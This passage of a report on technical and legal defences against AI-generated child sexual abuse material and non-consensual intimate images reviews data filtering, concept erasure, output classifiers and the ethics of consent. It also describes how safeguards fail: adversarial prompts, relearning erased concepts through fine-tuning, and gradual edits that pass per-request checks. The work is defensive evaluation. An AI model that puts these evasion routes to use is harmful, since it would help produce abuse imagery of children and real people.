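The figure of 7 to 12 attempts therefore does not show how many attempts CSAM would take on a commercial model. But it does mean that a developer who claims that filtering out children makes a model safe needs evidence that the filter removed the concept, and no automatic method the researchers tested came close to removing it. Testing a harmless stand-in that is harder to generate would improve the evidence, but a small model may be unable to generate it even without a filter, so researchers would need larger datasets and more computing power.

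### Filtering as one layer

Filtering the training data is more effective for a hosted model when the service also checks requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service blocks nine in ten abusive requests and suspends an account at the tenth block. If half of the requests that get through succeed, a user has a 42% chance of obtaining an image before suspension. If filtering cuts that success rate to one in twenty, the chance falls to 5%. Without request checks, the same filter only forces the user to make 54 more attempts, but with them, each attempt risks the account.

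If the success rate were 22%, as implied by the 12 attempts in Creţu and colleagues' test, the chance would still be about one in five. The calculation also assumes that the two safeguards fail independently and that the user has one account, but Creţu and colleagues point out that offenders can open several. Nobody has yet measured how much filtering adds to the other protections of a real service. Filtering cannot add much protection to an open-weight model, because users can make unlimited attempts in private.

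Filters have some value even if they don't stop a determined offender. They make a model less likely to produce explicit images in response to an innocent request, a risk that both OpenAI and Thorn describe. They also keep pictures from being used against the interests of the people in them. A filter that finds 94% of the children in a dataset is a poor barrier to CSAM, since the remaining 6% can be enough for a model to learn what a child looks like, but it still keeps the photographs it removes from being used in a way the families never agreed to.

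## Removing a concept from a trained model

Filtering training data comes too late for a model that is already trained, and some harmful abilities become apparent only after release. Developers can retrain on cleaner data, but this takes a lot of computation. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) put the figure for Stable Diffusion 2 at 150,000 GPU-hours, or about 17 years on a single graphics processor. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, a detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from an earlier model in the series and still found them in 417 from the retrained model.

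Concept removal alters a trained model's weights so that it stops producing a chosen concept. In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) timed five methods, which took between 30 seconds and a little over an hour per concept.

### Training a model away from a concept

The method that Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues proposed, known as ESD, starts with two identical copies of the model. A program freezes one copy and trains the other. The developer supplies only a word or short phrase for the concept, such as "nudity". At each step, the program uses the copy in training to make a partly finished picture from that word. It then runs the frozen copy on the picture twice, once with the word and once with no text, and combines the two noise estimates into a target:

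target = ε(x, t) − η × [ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

Here *x* is the partly finished picture, *t* is the stage it has reached, *c* is the word for the concept, ε is the frozen copy's estimate of the noise, and η sets the strength of the removal. The program adjusts the other copy so that its estimate, given the word, moves closer to the target, and repeats this 1,000 times.

The part in square brackets is the difference the word makes to the estimate. When a model generates a picture in the usual way, the program multiplies this difference, typically by about 7.5, to make the picture fit the prompt. ESD subtracts it instead. Suppose the estimate for one point in the picture is 0.50 without the word and 0.58 with it. The difference is 0.08, so with η = 1 the target is 0.42, which is below the estimate without the word instead of above it. After training on such targets, the model steers the picture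 away from nudity when the prompt contains the word "nudity".

The frozen copy provides everything the method needs, so the developer doesn't have to collect any pictures. Sexual content can therefore be removed without holding illegal images or using anyone's nude photographs.

With η = 1, ESD cut the 796 images by 83%, to 134. Raising η to 10 increased the reduction to 92%, but a classifier's accuracy on the model's pictures of ordinary objects then fell by 34%, compared with 7% when η was 1. *Obliviate* (2026) found a similar trade-off in models that build an image piece by piece. Some concepts are also hard to remove. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues tried to remove churches, the model sometimes dropped the crosses but still drew the buildings.

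### Changing the response to words, or the picture itself

*Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (2025), a survey, sorts methods partly by which part of the model they change. Many change the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of a prompt to parts of the picture. Other layers help to draw a car whether or not the prompt contains the word "car". ESD can train either kind. Its developers recommend training the cross-attention layers to remove an artist's style, which people usually request by name, and the other layers to remove nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't ask for it.

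A developer can also change the cross-attention layers by direct calculation, without any training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, do this with a method called UCE. These layers multiply the numbers for a phrase, *c*, by a table of weights, *W*. UCE finds the new table that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖Wc − v‖² over concepts to remove + Σ ‖Wc − W₀c‖² over concepts to keep

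*W₀* is the original table, and *v* is the output the developer wants instead, which for nudity is the output for a blank prompt. The first sum redirects the unwanted phrases, and the second holds the others in place. A computer can find an exact solution in under a minute. The method could remove 100 artists' styles with little loss of image quality. At 500, quality fell sharply, and FID, a standard error score that compares generated pictures with real ones, rose from about 15 to 72.

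Both sums depend on phrases, so a prompt that implies nudity without naming it may get past the edit. In *SafeGen*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore changed layers that process only the picture. They used 100 sets of three images: a nude, the same nude with a mosaic over the exposed parts, and an ordinary photograph of people. They left the prompt blank and trained the model to turn a noisy version of the nude into the mosaic version, and to restore the ordinary photograph unchanged. The ordinary photographs guard against a risk described in *ForceForget* (2026), that changes to these layers can spoil harmless pictures of people.

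Li, Yang and colleagues reported that SafeGen removed 99.4% of sexual content. *SafeGuider* (2025) later tested SafeGen with prompts written to defeat safeguards and found that it removed between 59% and 92%. *SafeGuider* promotes a rival defence, but the 99.4% figure also came from SafeGen's own developers. SafeGen also raises a consent problem that ESD avoids, because the nude images it uses came from a public collection of pornography, and the people in them probably never agreed to this use.

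### How researchers measure success

A test of concept removal has to check how often the concept still appears, whether image quality has suffered, and whether the model can still draw related things. Wei and colleagues tested 206 concepts using prompts that named each concept and, for most, prompts that described it without naming it. The table shows the percentage of images in which classifiers did not find the removed concept. MACE is a later method that, like UCE, changes how the model responds to words. "Unsafe content" covers seven categories, including sexual content, self-harm and hate.

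| Model | Celebrity, named | Unsafe content, named | Unsafe content, described at length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.3 | 47.1 | 60.6 |
| With ESD | 96.8 | 80.5 | 70.7 |
| With UCE | 99.7 | 62.4 | 66.7 |
| With MACE | 97.3 | 81.4 | 65.5 |

Removing a celebrity's name works very well by this measure. Unsafe content is much harder to remove, and the methods improved on the original model by only 5 to 10 percentage points when tested against long descriptions. The methods also passed the description test for celebrities, but this means little because the original model could rarely draw the right person from a description.

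*TEA* (2026) points out that scores for faces can also mislead because a picture with no face counts as a success, so a method could score well by ruining pictures of people. Researchers should therefore report what share of the images contain a face. *TEA*'s method kept that share at 96.8% or more while removing up to ten celebrities.

Nudity scores usually come from NudeNet, a detector that counts exposed body parts, so a sexualised picture of a clothed woman may not register. The detector shares its name with the dataset in which the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found abuse images.

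Removing a concept has side effects, mostly on similar concepts. After ESD removed a celebrity, the share of recognisable pictures of similar celebrities fell from 82% to 69%, while the share for randomly chosen celebrities barely changed. ESD also made the model more likely to draw a person as a man when the prompt didn't specify gender. Wei and colleagues write that ESD amplified ethnic bias as well, but the ethnic bias scores in their main table fell or stayed level.

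Most of these results come from an open-weight model released in 2022. Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, tested newer models. Their method replaces the layer that carries the text into the image network with one whose features they can switch off individually. On a model with 12 billion parameters, it reduced nudity detections from 605 to 153, compared with 173 for UCE. They also removed up to ten concepts one after another, as a company answering successive complaints would have to. As the edits accumulated, performance dropped sharply for UCE and another older method, but only gradually for the new one.

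### Deleted, or only blocked?

A model that stops drawing a concept when asked may have lost the ability to draw it, or the edit may only have blocked the usual way of triggering it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call these possibilities destruction and avoidance. They tested seven removal methods on ten objects and three art styles. With ordinary prompts, the removed concept appeared in fewer than 5% of images for every method. When the researchers searched for other inputs that might bring it back, it reappeared in 71% of images from the model edited with UCE, but in fewer than 1% with a cruder method that trains the model to get worse at the concept.

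The cruder method did more damage to unrelated concepts, which a classifier recognised in only 52% of that model's pictures, compared with 75% for UCE. This is roughly what we would expect if deep removal also destroys things the concept shares with its neighbours. Lu and colleagues also found that a method could pass one kind of test and fail another, so passing a single test doesn't show that a concept is gone.

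Removal methods are particularly weak against picture inputs. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested three methods on everyday objects. Given ordinary text prompts, the edited models reproduced the removed object in 15% to 27% of images, compared with 96% for the original model. When the tester supplied the object through a reference picture instead and had access to the model's weights, the rate could exceed 90%. Weng and colleagues conclude that the methods mainly disrupt the link between words and images. That is plausible, but the model may partly be copying the object from the reference picture.

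Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Erased but Recoverable*. They removed the concept "gun" and then fine-tuned the edited models on four pictures of a dog. After one common type of fine-tuning, the ESD-edited model's success rate at producing guns rose from 2% to 24%. Pictures of a dog can't teach a model what a gun looks like, so much of the ability must have survived the removal. The rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests only about 50 images per test, but a rise from one image to twelve is unlikely to be chance. UCE held up better here, rising from 8% to 10%. Their own method, which avoids editing the parts of the model that fine-tuning tends to preserve, rose from 0% to 6%.

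On this evidence, most current methods block a concept more than they delete it, though the balance differs from one method to another.

### What this means for hosted and open-weight models

Blocking a concept may work well enough to be useful in a hosted model, because the company controls fine-tuning and can limit the kinds of input users supply. Removal makes each abusive attempt less likely to succeed, much as filtering the training data does, and it costs far less. Checks on requests and finished pictures are still needed, particularly where users can upload photographs.

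Later work doesn't support the 2023 claim by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues that removing a concept from a model's weights makes them safe to distribute. Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that no current removal method, including theirs, can guarantee that a model won't relearn a concept when someone deliberately trains it on examples. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an attempt to alter weights in advance so that they resist unwanted fine-tuning, but an offender has unlimited time to find a way round such a defence. An edited version also doesn't replace original weights that people have already downloaded.

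Like filtering, removal still has some value in an open-weight model, because it reduces unrequested explicit pictures and stops some casual misuse.

### Removing one person's likeness

A celebrity whom a model can draw by name could ask the developer to remove that ability, and the results above suggest that a hosted service could largely do it. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports removing up to 100 celebrities at once while preserving others. Removing a celebrity can also damage pictures of people who resemble them. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (Shivam and Adjeroh, 2026) addresses this by adjusting the text encoder's output each time someone requests a picture. In tests on 100 celebrities, this method balanced removing the celebrity and preserving other people better than the alternatives tested. It suits a hosted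 model, since anyone running their own copy could leave the adjustment out.

Blocking a name does not protect someone whose likeness comes from an uploaded photograph. Researchers have only recently begun to work on this problem, according to *PIU* (2026). *PIU* retrains a face generator so that one person's face comes out as somebody else's. *IREU* (2026) changes only the component that reads the uploaded photograph, so that the finished portrait shows a different identity.

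These methods come closer to what a victim needs. But she would have to give each company her photographs, as she would to withdraw a picture from training data, and the protection would not cover models run by anyone else.

A model may stop producing images of someone while her photographs continue to influence its weights, so removing a likeness does not amount to withdrawing consent to training. *TILDE* (2026) presents concept removal partly as a response to the GDPR's right to erasure. But Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues aim to suppress a concept, which they distinguish from making a model behave as if it had never been trained on particular pictures.

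To prevent NCII, a developer would usually do better to remove the model's ability to produce nudity. That protects people without requiring them to identify themselves or even know they are at risk. As with filtering, it also stops the model from producing lawful nudes, and Wei and colleagues found that unsafe content is much harder to remove than a celebrity's name.

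## Filtering requests and outputs, and testing the filters

A company that hosts its model can stop customers from misusing it even if the model is still able to make exploitative images. The company can check each request, any uploaded photograph and the finished picture before anyone sees it. These checks could catch a man who uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks for a sexual version of it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes such checks for an image generator from September 2026, which OpenAI followed with Images 2.6 in November.

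### From the account to the finished picture

A user's account gives the service some information about him before he types anything. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), children under 13 may not use the company's products, and users whom the company believes to be under 18 face extra limits. These rules may make it harder for one pupil to target another, but they don't affect an adult. An adult's account matters because the company can suspend it.

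Someone who uses another company's app built on OpenAI's model may not have an OpenAI account, so much depends on the app's developer. In *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI asks developers to consider misuse from the earliest stage, especially if their products allow uploads or image editing.

A language model compares the user's written request with the service's rules and can refuse it before the image generator runs. This handles paraphrases better than a list of banned words. When the request concerns a child, refusing at this point also has a legal advantage, because the service never creates an illegal image.

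OpenAI checks uploaded photographs by comparing them with the hashes of known CSAM and running Thorn's classifier to look for uncatalogued abuse images. Neither check will flag an ordinary portrait of a colleague. The photograph and the request have to be judged together, since an instruction to change someone's outfit to swimwear is routine for a clothing catalogue but abusive when the photograph shows a schoolgirl. In Images 2.5, a second model trained to reason about safety rules examines all the text and images that go into the generator and can stop the generation.

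If the request gets through, data filtering and concept removal may still lead the generator to produce something harmless, such as a fully clothed woman. The safety model then examines the finished picture and can withhold it. Video needs more checks, and OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* lists prompts, frames of the finished video and audio transcripts among the things its classifiers examine.

Early output filters were much cruder. The one supplied with Stable Diffusion in 2022 turned each finished picture into a list of numbers and compared it with stored lists for a few unwanted concepts. If the match was too close, the user saw a black square. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* leaves most of its headings blank, so it gave little information about what the filter covered. Rando, Paleka and colleagues worked out in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (2022)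 that it checked only for sexual content, not violence or gore. Anyone running the model on their own computer could also remove the filter.

A picture that passes every check in Images 2.5 carries an invisible watermark and a record of its origin in its metadata. These may later help a victim show that an image is fake, but they don't prevent abuse.

### What happens after a block

A user whose request is refused can try again, so the company also has to keep records and act on them. Runway, which makes video generators, promises in *Our Approach to Child Safety* to permanently ban users for sexual content involving children and, where appropriate, to report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

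OpenAI added a milder step in November 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes warnings that interrupt attempts to find abusive material, explain the consequences and point the user towards help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. The company has also joined Lantern, a programme for exchanging signals about child exploitation between companies, which may help when a banned user moves to another service.

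A report to NCMEC may contain the image and information about the user and the child. NCMEC reviews the report and passes it to the police. OpenAI explains that a company may file several reports about one user or image and add supplements later, so the number of reports is a poor measure of the number of offenders. The number of reports also doesn't equal the number of images. OpenAI told the US Senate in a letter that it sent 947 reports covering 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024.

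NCMEC deals with children, so if the colleague in the photograph is an adult, blocking the request produces no comparable report, and she will probably never learn that someone made it.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts written to produce pictures that break its rules. Each prompt could end in an acceptable picture, a block, or a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. The results below are for sexual content and compare the two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, with the older Images 2.0.

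| Model | Acceptable picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% |
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% |

The percentages are consistent with a test of only 193 prompts, in which four forbidden pictures got through with the old model, and one and two with the new ones. A single failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, and OpenAI notes that none of the differences in forbidden pictures shown is statistically significant. The result is good evidence that most such prompts fail to produce a forbidden picture, but only weak evidence that the system has improved.

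Only 10% of the sexual prompts given to Sunburst ended in an acceptable picture, compared with 77% of prompts across all categories, so protection against sexual images depends almost entirely on blocking. OpenAI doesn't report results for each layer separately, so it is unclear whether the early checks stopped these prompts before they reached the generator, or whether the generator would have made the forbidden pictures.

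If one attempt in 193 succeeds, a user would need nearly 580 attempts for a 95% chance of getting a forbidden picture, and more than 500 of them would be blocked. That should be enough to lose the account, if somebody acts on the blocks. But the success rate is an average, and some prompts may work every time. A user who finds one can keep using it without being blocked.

The card has no separate result for NCII and no result labelled as covering sexual images of children. It puts compromising pictures of real people in a mixed category with religious satire and attempts to trick the system. In that category, 1.64% of Sunburst's pictures got past the checks. A company that wanted to show how well it protects the colleague in the photograph would test that case with photographs of consenting adults and publish the result.

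### Why most blocks can be mistakes

The card also omits how often the checks block harmless requests. Without that figure, nobody can judge the rate of forbidden pictures, because a service that blocked every request would have a rate of zero.

A hypothetical service generates 10 million images a day, of which 0.1% break its rules. Its filter catches 98% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

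| | Breaks the rules | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,800 | 99,900 | 109,700 |
| Let through | 200 | 9,890,100 | 9,890,300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

The filter correctly blocks 9,800 violating images and misses 200. It also wrongly blocks 99,900 harmless images, so only about 9% of its 109,700 blocks are correct. Although the filter is quite accurate, there are so many harmless images that even 1% of them far outnumber the violations.

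The share of correct blocks falls as abuse becomes rarer. If only 0.01% of images broke the rules, about 1% of the filter's blocks would be correct. In a laboratory test where half of the images were abusive, 99% of its blocks would be correct. ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety tools, warns of this gap between test results and real traffic in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). A developer who reads "99% precision" on a product page should therefore ask how common abuse was in the test.

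Real services are much larger than the invented one. People make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). At the invented error rates, filters would miss about 11,400 images and wrongly block about 5.7 million every day. The true rates may be far better or worse.

### Choosing a threshold

OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free classifier for text and images that returns a score for each category of harm as well as a yes-or-no flag. A developer can accept the flag or apply their own threshold to the score. A stricter threshold misses less harmful content but wrongly flags more harmless content, and a looser one does the reverse.

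Adding more checks catches more violating images but also blocks more harmless ones. If two independent checks each catch 90% of violating images and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones, and either can block an image, together they miss only 1% of violating images but block nearly 2% of harmless ones. In practice they will miss more than 1%, because classifiers often miss the same images.

The right threshold also depends on what the service does when an image is flagged. Wrongly withholding a picture is an annoyance, but a wrongful ban can deprive someone of their work, and a wrongful report can lead to a police visit. A service can reasonably block on a modest score, but it should require a much higher score and a human reviewer before it reports anybody. Human review on this scale is expensive. If one person could check 500 images a day, the invented service would need about 220 people to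 review every blocked image.

### Art, medicine and sex education

Wrong blocks affect some users more than others. A classifier for sexual content makes most of its mistakes on images that resemble sexual content, such as life drawings, diagrams of breast self-examination, leaflets on breastfeeding and lessons about contraception. Suppose one harmless image in 50 is of this kind, and that these images account for all of the wrong blocks in the example. A filter that blocks 1% of harmless images would then block half of these. The service could accurately report the 1% figure and still be nearly useless to a midwife or an art teacher.

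Material about puberty is especially hard to filter because it concerns children's bodies and children are a legitimate audience for it. A strict threshold will block some good teaching material, but most developers would accept that because teachers can use existing diagrams and letting exploitative imagery through would do far more harm.

Services can be more permissive with images of adult bodies. A medical diagram or a drawing of an invented adult depicts no identifiable person, so a service can permit it without exposing anyone to NCII. A strict rule for photographs of real people and a looser one for diagrams would avoid blocking many legitimate users. OpenAI says it has moved from matching images to categories of content towards judging whether an output would do real harm. This should reduce such blocks, but OpenAI has published no figures showing that it does.

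### Classifiers for new abuse images

Services also need classifiers for CSAM that is not on any hash list. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* counted fewer than five on the market, with Thorn's and Google's accounting for most of the use that platforms disclose. Their makers had published little about how well they worked.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a new classifier of this kind, which it offers free to approved organisations. According to ROOST, the card is the first for any CSAM classifier. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier with NCMEC, using restricted data from past cases.

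OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, so its flags would be correct about twice as often. Results from early users were more mixed. At fal, a company that hosts image generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At the video company invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. Some of the remaining cases may still have broken company rules without being new CSAM, but at these rates a flag alone should not trigger a report.

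*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) also describes a worrying result from the card. The main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups, so it missed two and a half to four times as large a share. If the test images resemble real ones, abuse of Black children is more likely to go unnoticed, and a service that used the classifier on its outputs might let through more generated abuse images of them. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that American racial categories are a rough proxy for appearance, and that rival classifiers may be no better, since their makers publish nothing comparable.

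They praise OpenAI for publishing the result. One of them, Camille François, works for ROOST, which helped launch the classifier, but the praise seems deserved. Thorn had warned of such a gap in 2024, but buyers had no public figures they could use to check for it.

ROOST's card lists other weaknesses, including poorer results for the youngest children and no tests on video. The lack of video testing matters more as AI-generated abuse videos become more common. A service can run the classifier on single frames, but how well that works is unknown.

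### Harm that builds up over a conversation

People usually edit a picture in several steps, looking at each result before asking for the next change. A check that compares each request only with the previous picture may approve every small change, even though it would have refused a request for the final picture at the start.

A filter that scores each request separately ignores evidence that builds up over a conversation. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attempt at abuse, and a certain kind of request is twice as common in abusive conversations as in innocent ones. After one such request, the probability of abuse is only about 0.2%, too low for any sensible threshold to block. Each further request of this kind doubles the odds, so after ten the probability is about 50%. The filter would still score the tenth request at about 0.2%.

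The real gain would be smaller, because requests in a conversation aren't independent. Someone designing a swimwear catalogue will make many similar requests for innocent reasons. Still, a service could compare each new picture with the photograph the user first uploaded and count near-misses across the whole account.

Checking the finished picture partly solves the problem, because nudity is visible in it however many steps the user took to produce it. It helps less when the harm depends on something earlier in the conversation, such as a user's remark that the woman in the photograph is a classmate, or is fifteen. OpenAI reviews some activity afterwards as well as while it is happening, which can reveal a pattern that individual checks missed, but by then the user may already have the picture.

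### Why no filter can see consent

A filter that receives only a photograph and a written request cannot determine whether the person depicted has consented. Suppose an adult performer uploads her own publicity photograph and asks for a nude version to sell, and a stranger then uploads the same photograph with the same request, without her consent. The filter gives both requests the same score because it calculates the score from identical pixels and words. Training it on more data would not change this.

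The service therefore needs either evidence from outside the picture, such as proof of the performer's identity and agreement, or a rule that doesn't depend on consent, such as OpenAI's ban on sexual deepfakes of real people. Such a ban blocks the performer's requests as well as a stranger's, but no classifier can determine consent, and it is easier to judge whether a picture is sexual and whether it shows a real person.

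Filters still make mistakes on the easier questions, and they also make mistakes when judging age. A service that permits sexual images of invented adults has to refuse those that depict anyone under 18, but people slightly younger and slightly older than 18 can look alike. Setting the threshold well above 18 protects more children, and refusing some images of young adults is a small drawback.

### Testing without committing a crime

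OpenAI could test its sexual content filters by trying to get past them. In general, nobody can test CSAM filters this way, because a successful test would create an illegal image. Developers can lawfully test a detector if a body such as NCMEC, which already holds abuse images, runs the test or controls access to the data. Testing whether a generator can be made to produce new abuse images is much harder.

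In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models. The IWF, which already has legal permission to view, assess and keep abuse images, welcomed the plan and offered to act as an independent auditor before and after a model's release. In March 2026 the bill was at its report stage in the House of Lords, and the IWF expected it to become law within weeks. After royal assent, ministers would still have to choose the testers before any tests could start.

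Developers now have no measure of how often attempts to generate exploitative images succeed, and authorised testing would give them one. It would work best before release, when the company can still retrain the model or keep its weights private. However, the authorisation would not protect a tester working in another country, and a British tester might be able to tell an American company how many attempts had succeeded but not send it the images.

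Testers in the United States risk prosecution under federal CSAM laws if a generated image depicts a real child, and under obscenity law if the child is entirely invented. A federal district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated material, but the IWF notes that this protection doesn't extend to production. The ruling is little help to testers, because their work involves producing images. Good intentions might persuade a prosecutor not to bring a case, but a careful university or company wouldn't want to rely on that.

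### What testers do instead

A developer can test the text check, the system's first barrier, without producing any images. They disconnect the generator, send the check written requests for abuse material and count how many it refuses. This test doesn't show what the generator would have done with the requests that got through.

Testers can also check separately whether the model can draw children in ordinary scenes and whether it can draw nude adults. If it can't do one of these after many attempts, it is less likely to be able to combine them. If it can do both, as many general models can, the developer should assume the danger is real, but the test doesn't show how often an attempt would succeed. Testing harmless combinations, such as the child wearing glasses in Creţu and colleagues' experiment, does give a success rate, but for a different and probably easier task.

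Results for adult sexual content are another substitute, and the easiest to obtain. They may understate how well filters protect children, because companies often apply stricter checks to content involving them, or overstate it, because checks on apparent age add their own errors.

Finally, a company can learn from real attempts on its service by having reviewers confirm or reject what the filters flag, as they did at fal. This shows how many of the flags are correct, but not how many violating images the filters miss. To estimate that, reviewers would have to check a random sample of the images that got through. In the invented example, the filter let through nearly 9.9 million images, of which 200 were violating. Reviewers would therefore look at about 49,000 images for each violating one they found, and almost all of them would be users' private, harmless images.

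A second classifier could make the search far quicker by picking out the most suspicious pictures for review, but it would miss whatever both classifiers are bad at recognising. Independent tests on a shared collection of known abuse images would help reveal these weaknesses. OpenAI's card calls for such tests, and ROOST has begun research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of detection tools.

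## Consent of the person depicted

Suppose a man uses a colleague's holiday photograph to make a nude picture of her. Nobody photographed her undressed or touched her, and philosophers disagree about how he has wronged her. Their answers affect whether she has a complaint if he never shares the picture, if he labels it as fake, or if she is famous. They also affect what permission a service should need before it makes a sexual image of a real person.

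### Why the usual objections fall short

Harm explains what is wrong in most real cases. *There is nothing fake about the harm*, a study of victims, found lasting damage to wellbeing, reputation, safety and employment. Many victims were also distressed at having to prove the images were fake. But most of these harms begin only when someone else sees the image or the person depicted learns of it, so they don't explain what is wrong with making it.

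In *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, Benn (2025) rejects two other explanations, defamation and privacy. Defamation involves portraying someone as depraved or ridiculous. A fabricated image of a child being abused does neither, yet it clearly wrongs the child. Violating privacy involves intruding on something private, but a public photograph combined with an invented body reveals nothing about the person's real body. The colleague may feel exposed, but on Benn's view the picture only simulates an intrusion.

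Benn argues that sexual images need their own consent, separate from consent to whatever they show. If the owner of a rented flat secretly films a couple having sex, the recording wrongs them because they consented to the sex but not to being filmed. If the wrong lies in making a sexual image of someone without consent, it can also occur when no sexual act took place.

### Four accounts of the wrong

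The philosopher Carl Öhman described the "pervert's dilemma" in 2020. Most people would condemn a man for fabricating a sexual image of someone even if nobody else could ever see it, but they don't usually condemn private sexual fantasies. *Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) discusses Öhman's answer, which is to look beyond the individual man to the makers, viewers and misogyny that together reduce women to sexual objects. A seemingly private image is part of that system in a way that a passing thought seems not to be. Kirkpatrick objects that a rich, heterosexual man would also be wronged by a fabricated sexual image of himself. This objection seems right. Öhman's answer helps explain why such images of women are especially serious, but it doesn't explain why every depicted person has a complaint.

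de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, proposes a right to digital self-representation. It draws on Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means to our own ends, and on the philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty's view that people do not simply have bodies but are their bodies. Other people know us largely by our faces and voices, so a realistic fake interferes with our identity in a way that an insult does not. One woman whose face appeared in a sexual deepfake said she desperately wanted to say, "That's not me!" De Ruiter judges a deepfake by whether the person would object to it, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended.

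Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins focus on distribution. In Kirkpatrick's summary, they argue that people have a right not to have others tamper with their social identity, because everyone has an interest in shaping their own relationships. Deliberately spreading a non-veridical image, one that shows something that did not happen, violates that right. Story and Jenkins call this a *pro tanto* wrong, which means it always counts against an action but other reasons could outweigh it.

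Benn's own account is based on two ways a picture can be "of" someone. It can look like her, or it can come from a photograph taken with her in front of the camera. The second connection can hold even if nobody recognises her, as in a blurred photograph of her body. Benn argues that editing a photograph does not automatically break this connection, though it does break at some point, for instance if only a single pixel of the original remains. Benn leaves open where that point is, and notes that if the connection never broke, everyone whose photographs were used to train a model might have a claim over the sexual images it produced.

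### If the image stays private

Benn's account applies as soon as the man makes the picture, because he needs the woman's consent to make it. But Story and Jenkins think that creating and viewing such an image in private may not be inherently wrong, since nobody has interfered with her relationships.

De Ruiter's position is harder to classify. Kirkpatrick reads it as explaining only the wrong of distribution, but de Ruiter states that a sexual deepfake would wrong the person shown even if she were the only one to see it. Still, much of the argument concerns how others perceive us and how victims react to seeing themselves, so it explains less about cases where only the maker ever knows the deepfake exists.

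Kirkpatrick compares making a sexual picture of someone that stays secret forever to trespass. Someone who enters your house while you are away and leaves everything untouched has still wronged you, because deciding who may enter is up to you. Kirkpatrick argues that people should likewise have authority over the use of their faces and voices to generate new performances. A fantasy doesn't infringe that authority because it stays in the mind, but a generated picture is an object that somebody made from the person's likeness. Kirkpatrick admits that not everyone will share the intuition that a permanently secret picture wrongs the person depicted.

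Permanent secrecy is also rare in practice, because files leak, devices get stolen, and relationships end. Even a picture that never leaves its maker's computer may change how he treats the woman depicted. Young (2026), in *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, illustrates this with an engineer in *Star Trek* who falls for a simulation of a colleague and later meets the real woman with expectations formed by the simulation. Young is concerned with interactive replicas, which can respond to the user and build up a history with him. A man who has spent months with a sexual chatbot modelled on a colleague might well bring similar expectations to work.

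The maker of an image cannot guarantee that it will stay secret, and the woman depicted would suffer most if it got out, so there is good reason to require her consent before he makes it. A service or legislator can act on this reason without settling whether a perfectly secret image is wrong.

### If a label says it is fake

A label saying that an image is fabricated can prevent some of the damage. An employer who knows the image is fake has less reason to believe anything false about the woman shown, and she may no longer have to prove that it is fake. On de Ruiter's account, the label addresses the deception, but the image still wrongs her if she would object to it. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, cites a growing body of research that treats making and circulating these images without consent as the central harm, rather than deceiving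 viewers.

Images labelled as fake are harder to fit into Story and Jenkins's account, which depends on false images affecting someone's social identity. A clear label may leave people's beliefs about the person depicted unchanged. But images affect more than beliefs, since classmates who know that a picture is fake can still pass it round, laugh at it and think of it whenever they see that person.

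Kirkpatrick tests the role of falsehood with an example that shows nothing untrue. A film-maker hires a body double to re-enact a scene from an adult performer's published film, then uses AI to add the performer's face. The result matches the original frame by frame, so it shows something the performer really did and had already agreed to publish. Kirkpatrick argues that it still wrongs the performer, just as a creditor would wrong you by forging your signature on a cheque for exactly the amount you owed, because only you had the authority to sign.

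This supports the view that the wrong lies in the lack of permission, since neither a label nor accurate content provides it. A label also helps a survivor less when offenders have used images of her childhood abuse to generate new ones, because she knows the abuse was real.

### Public figures, satire and art

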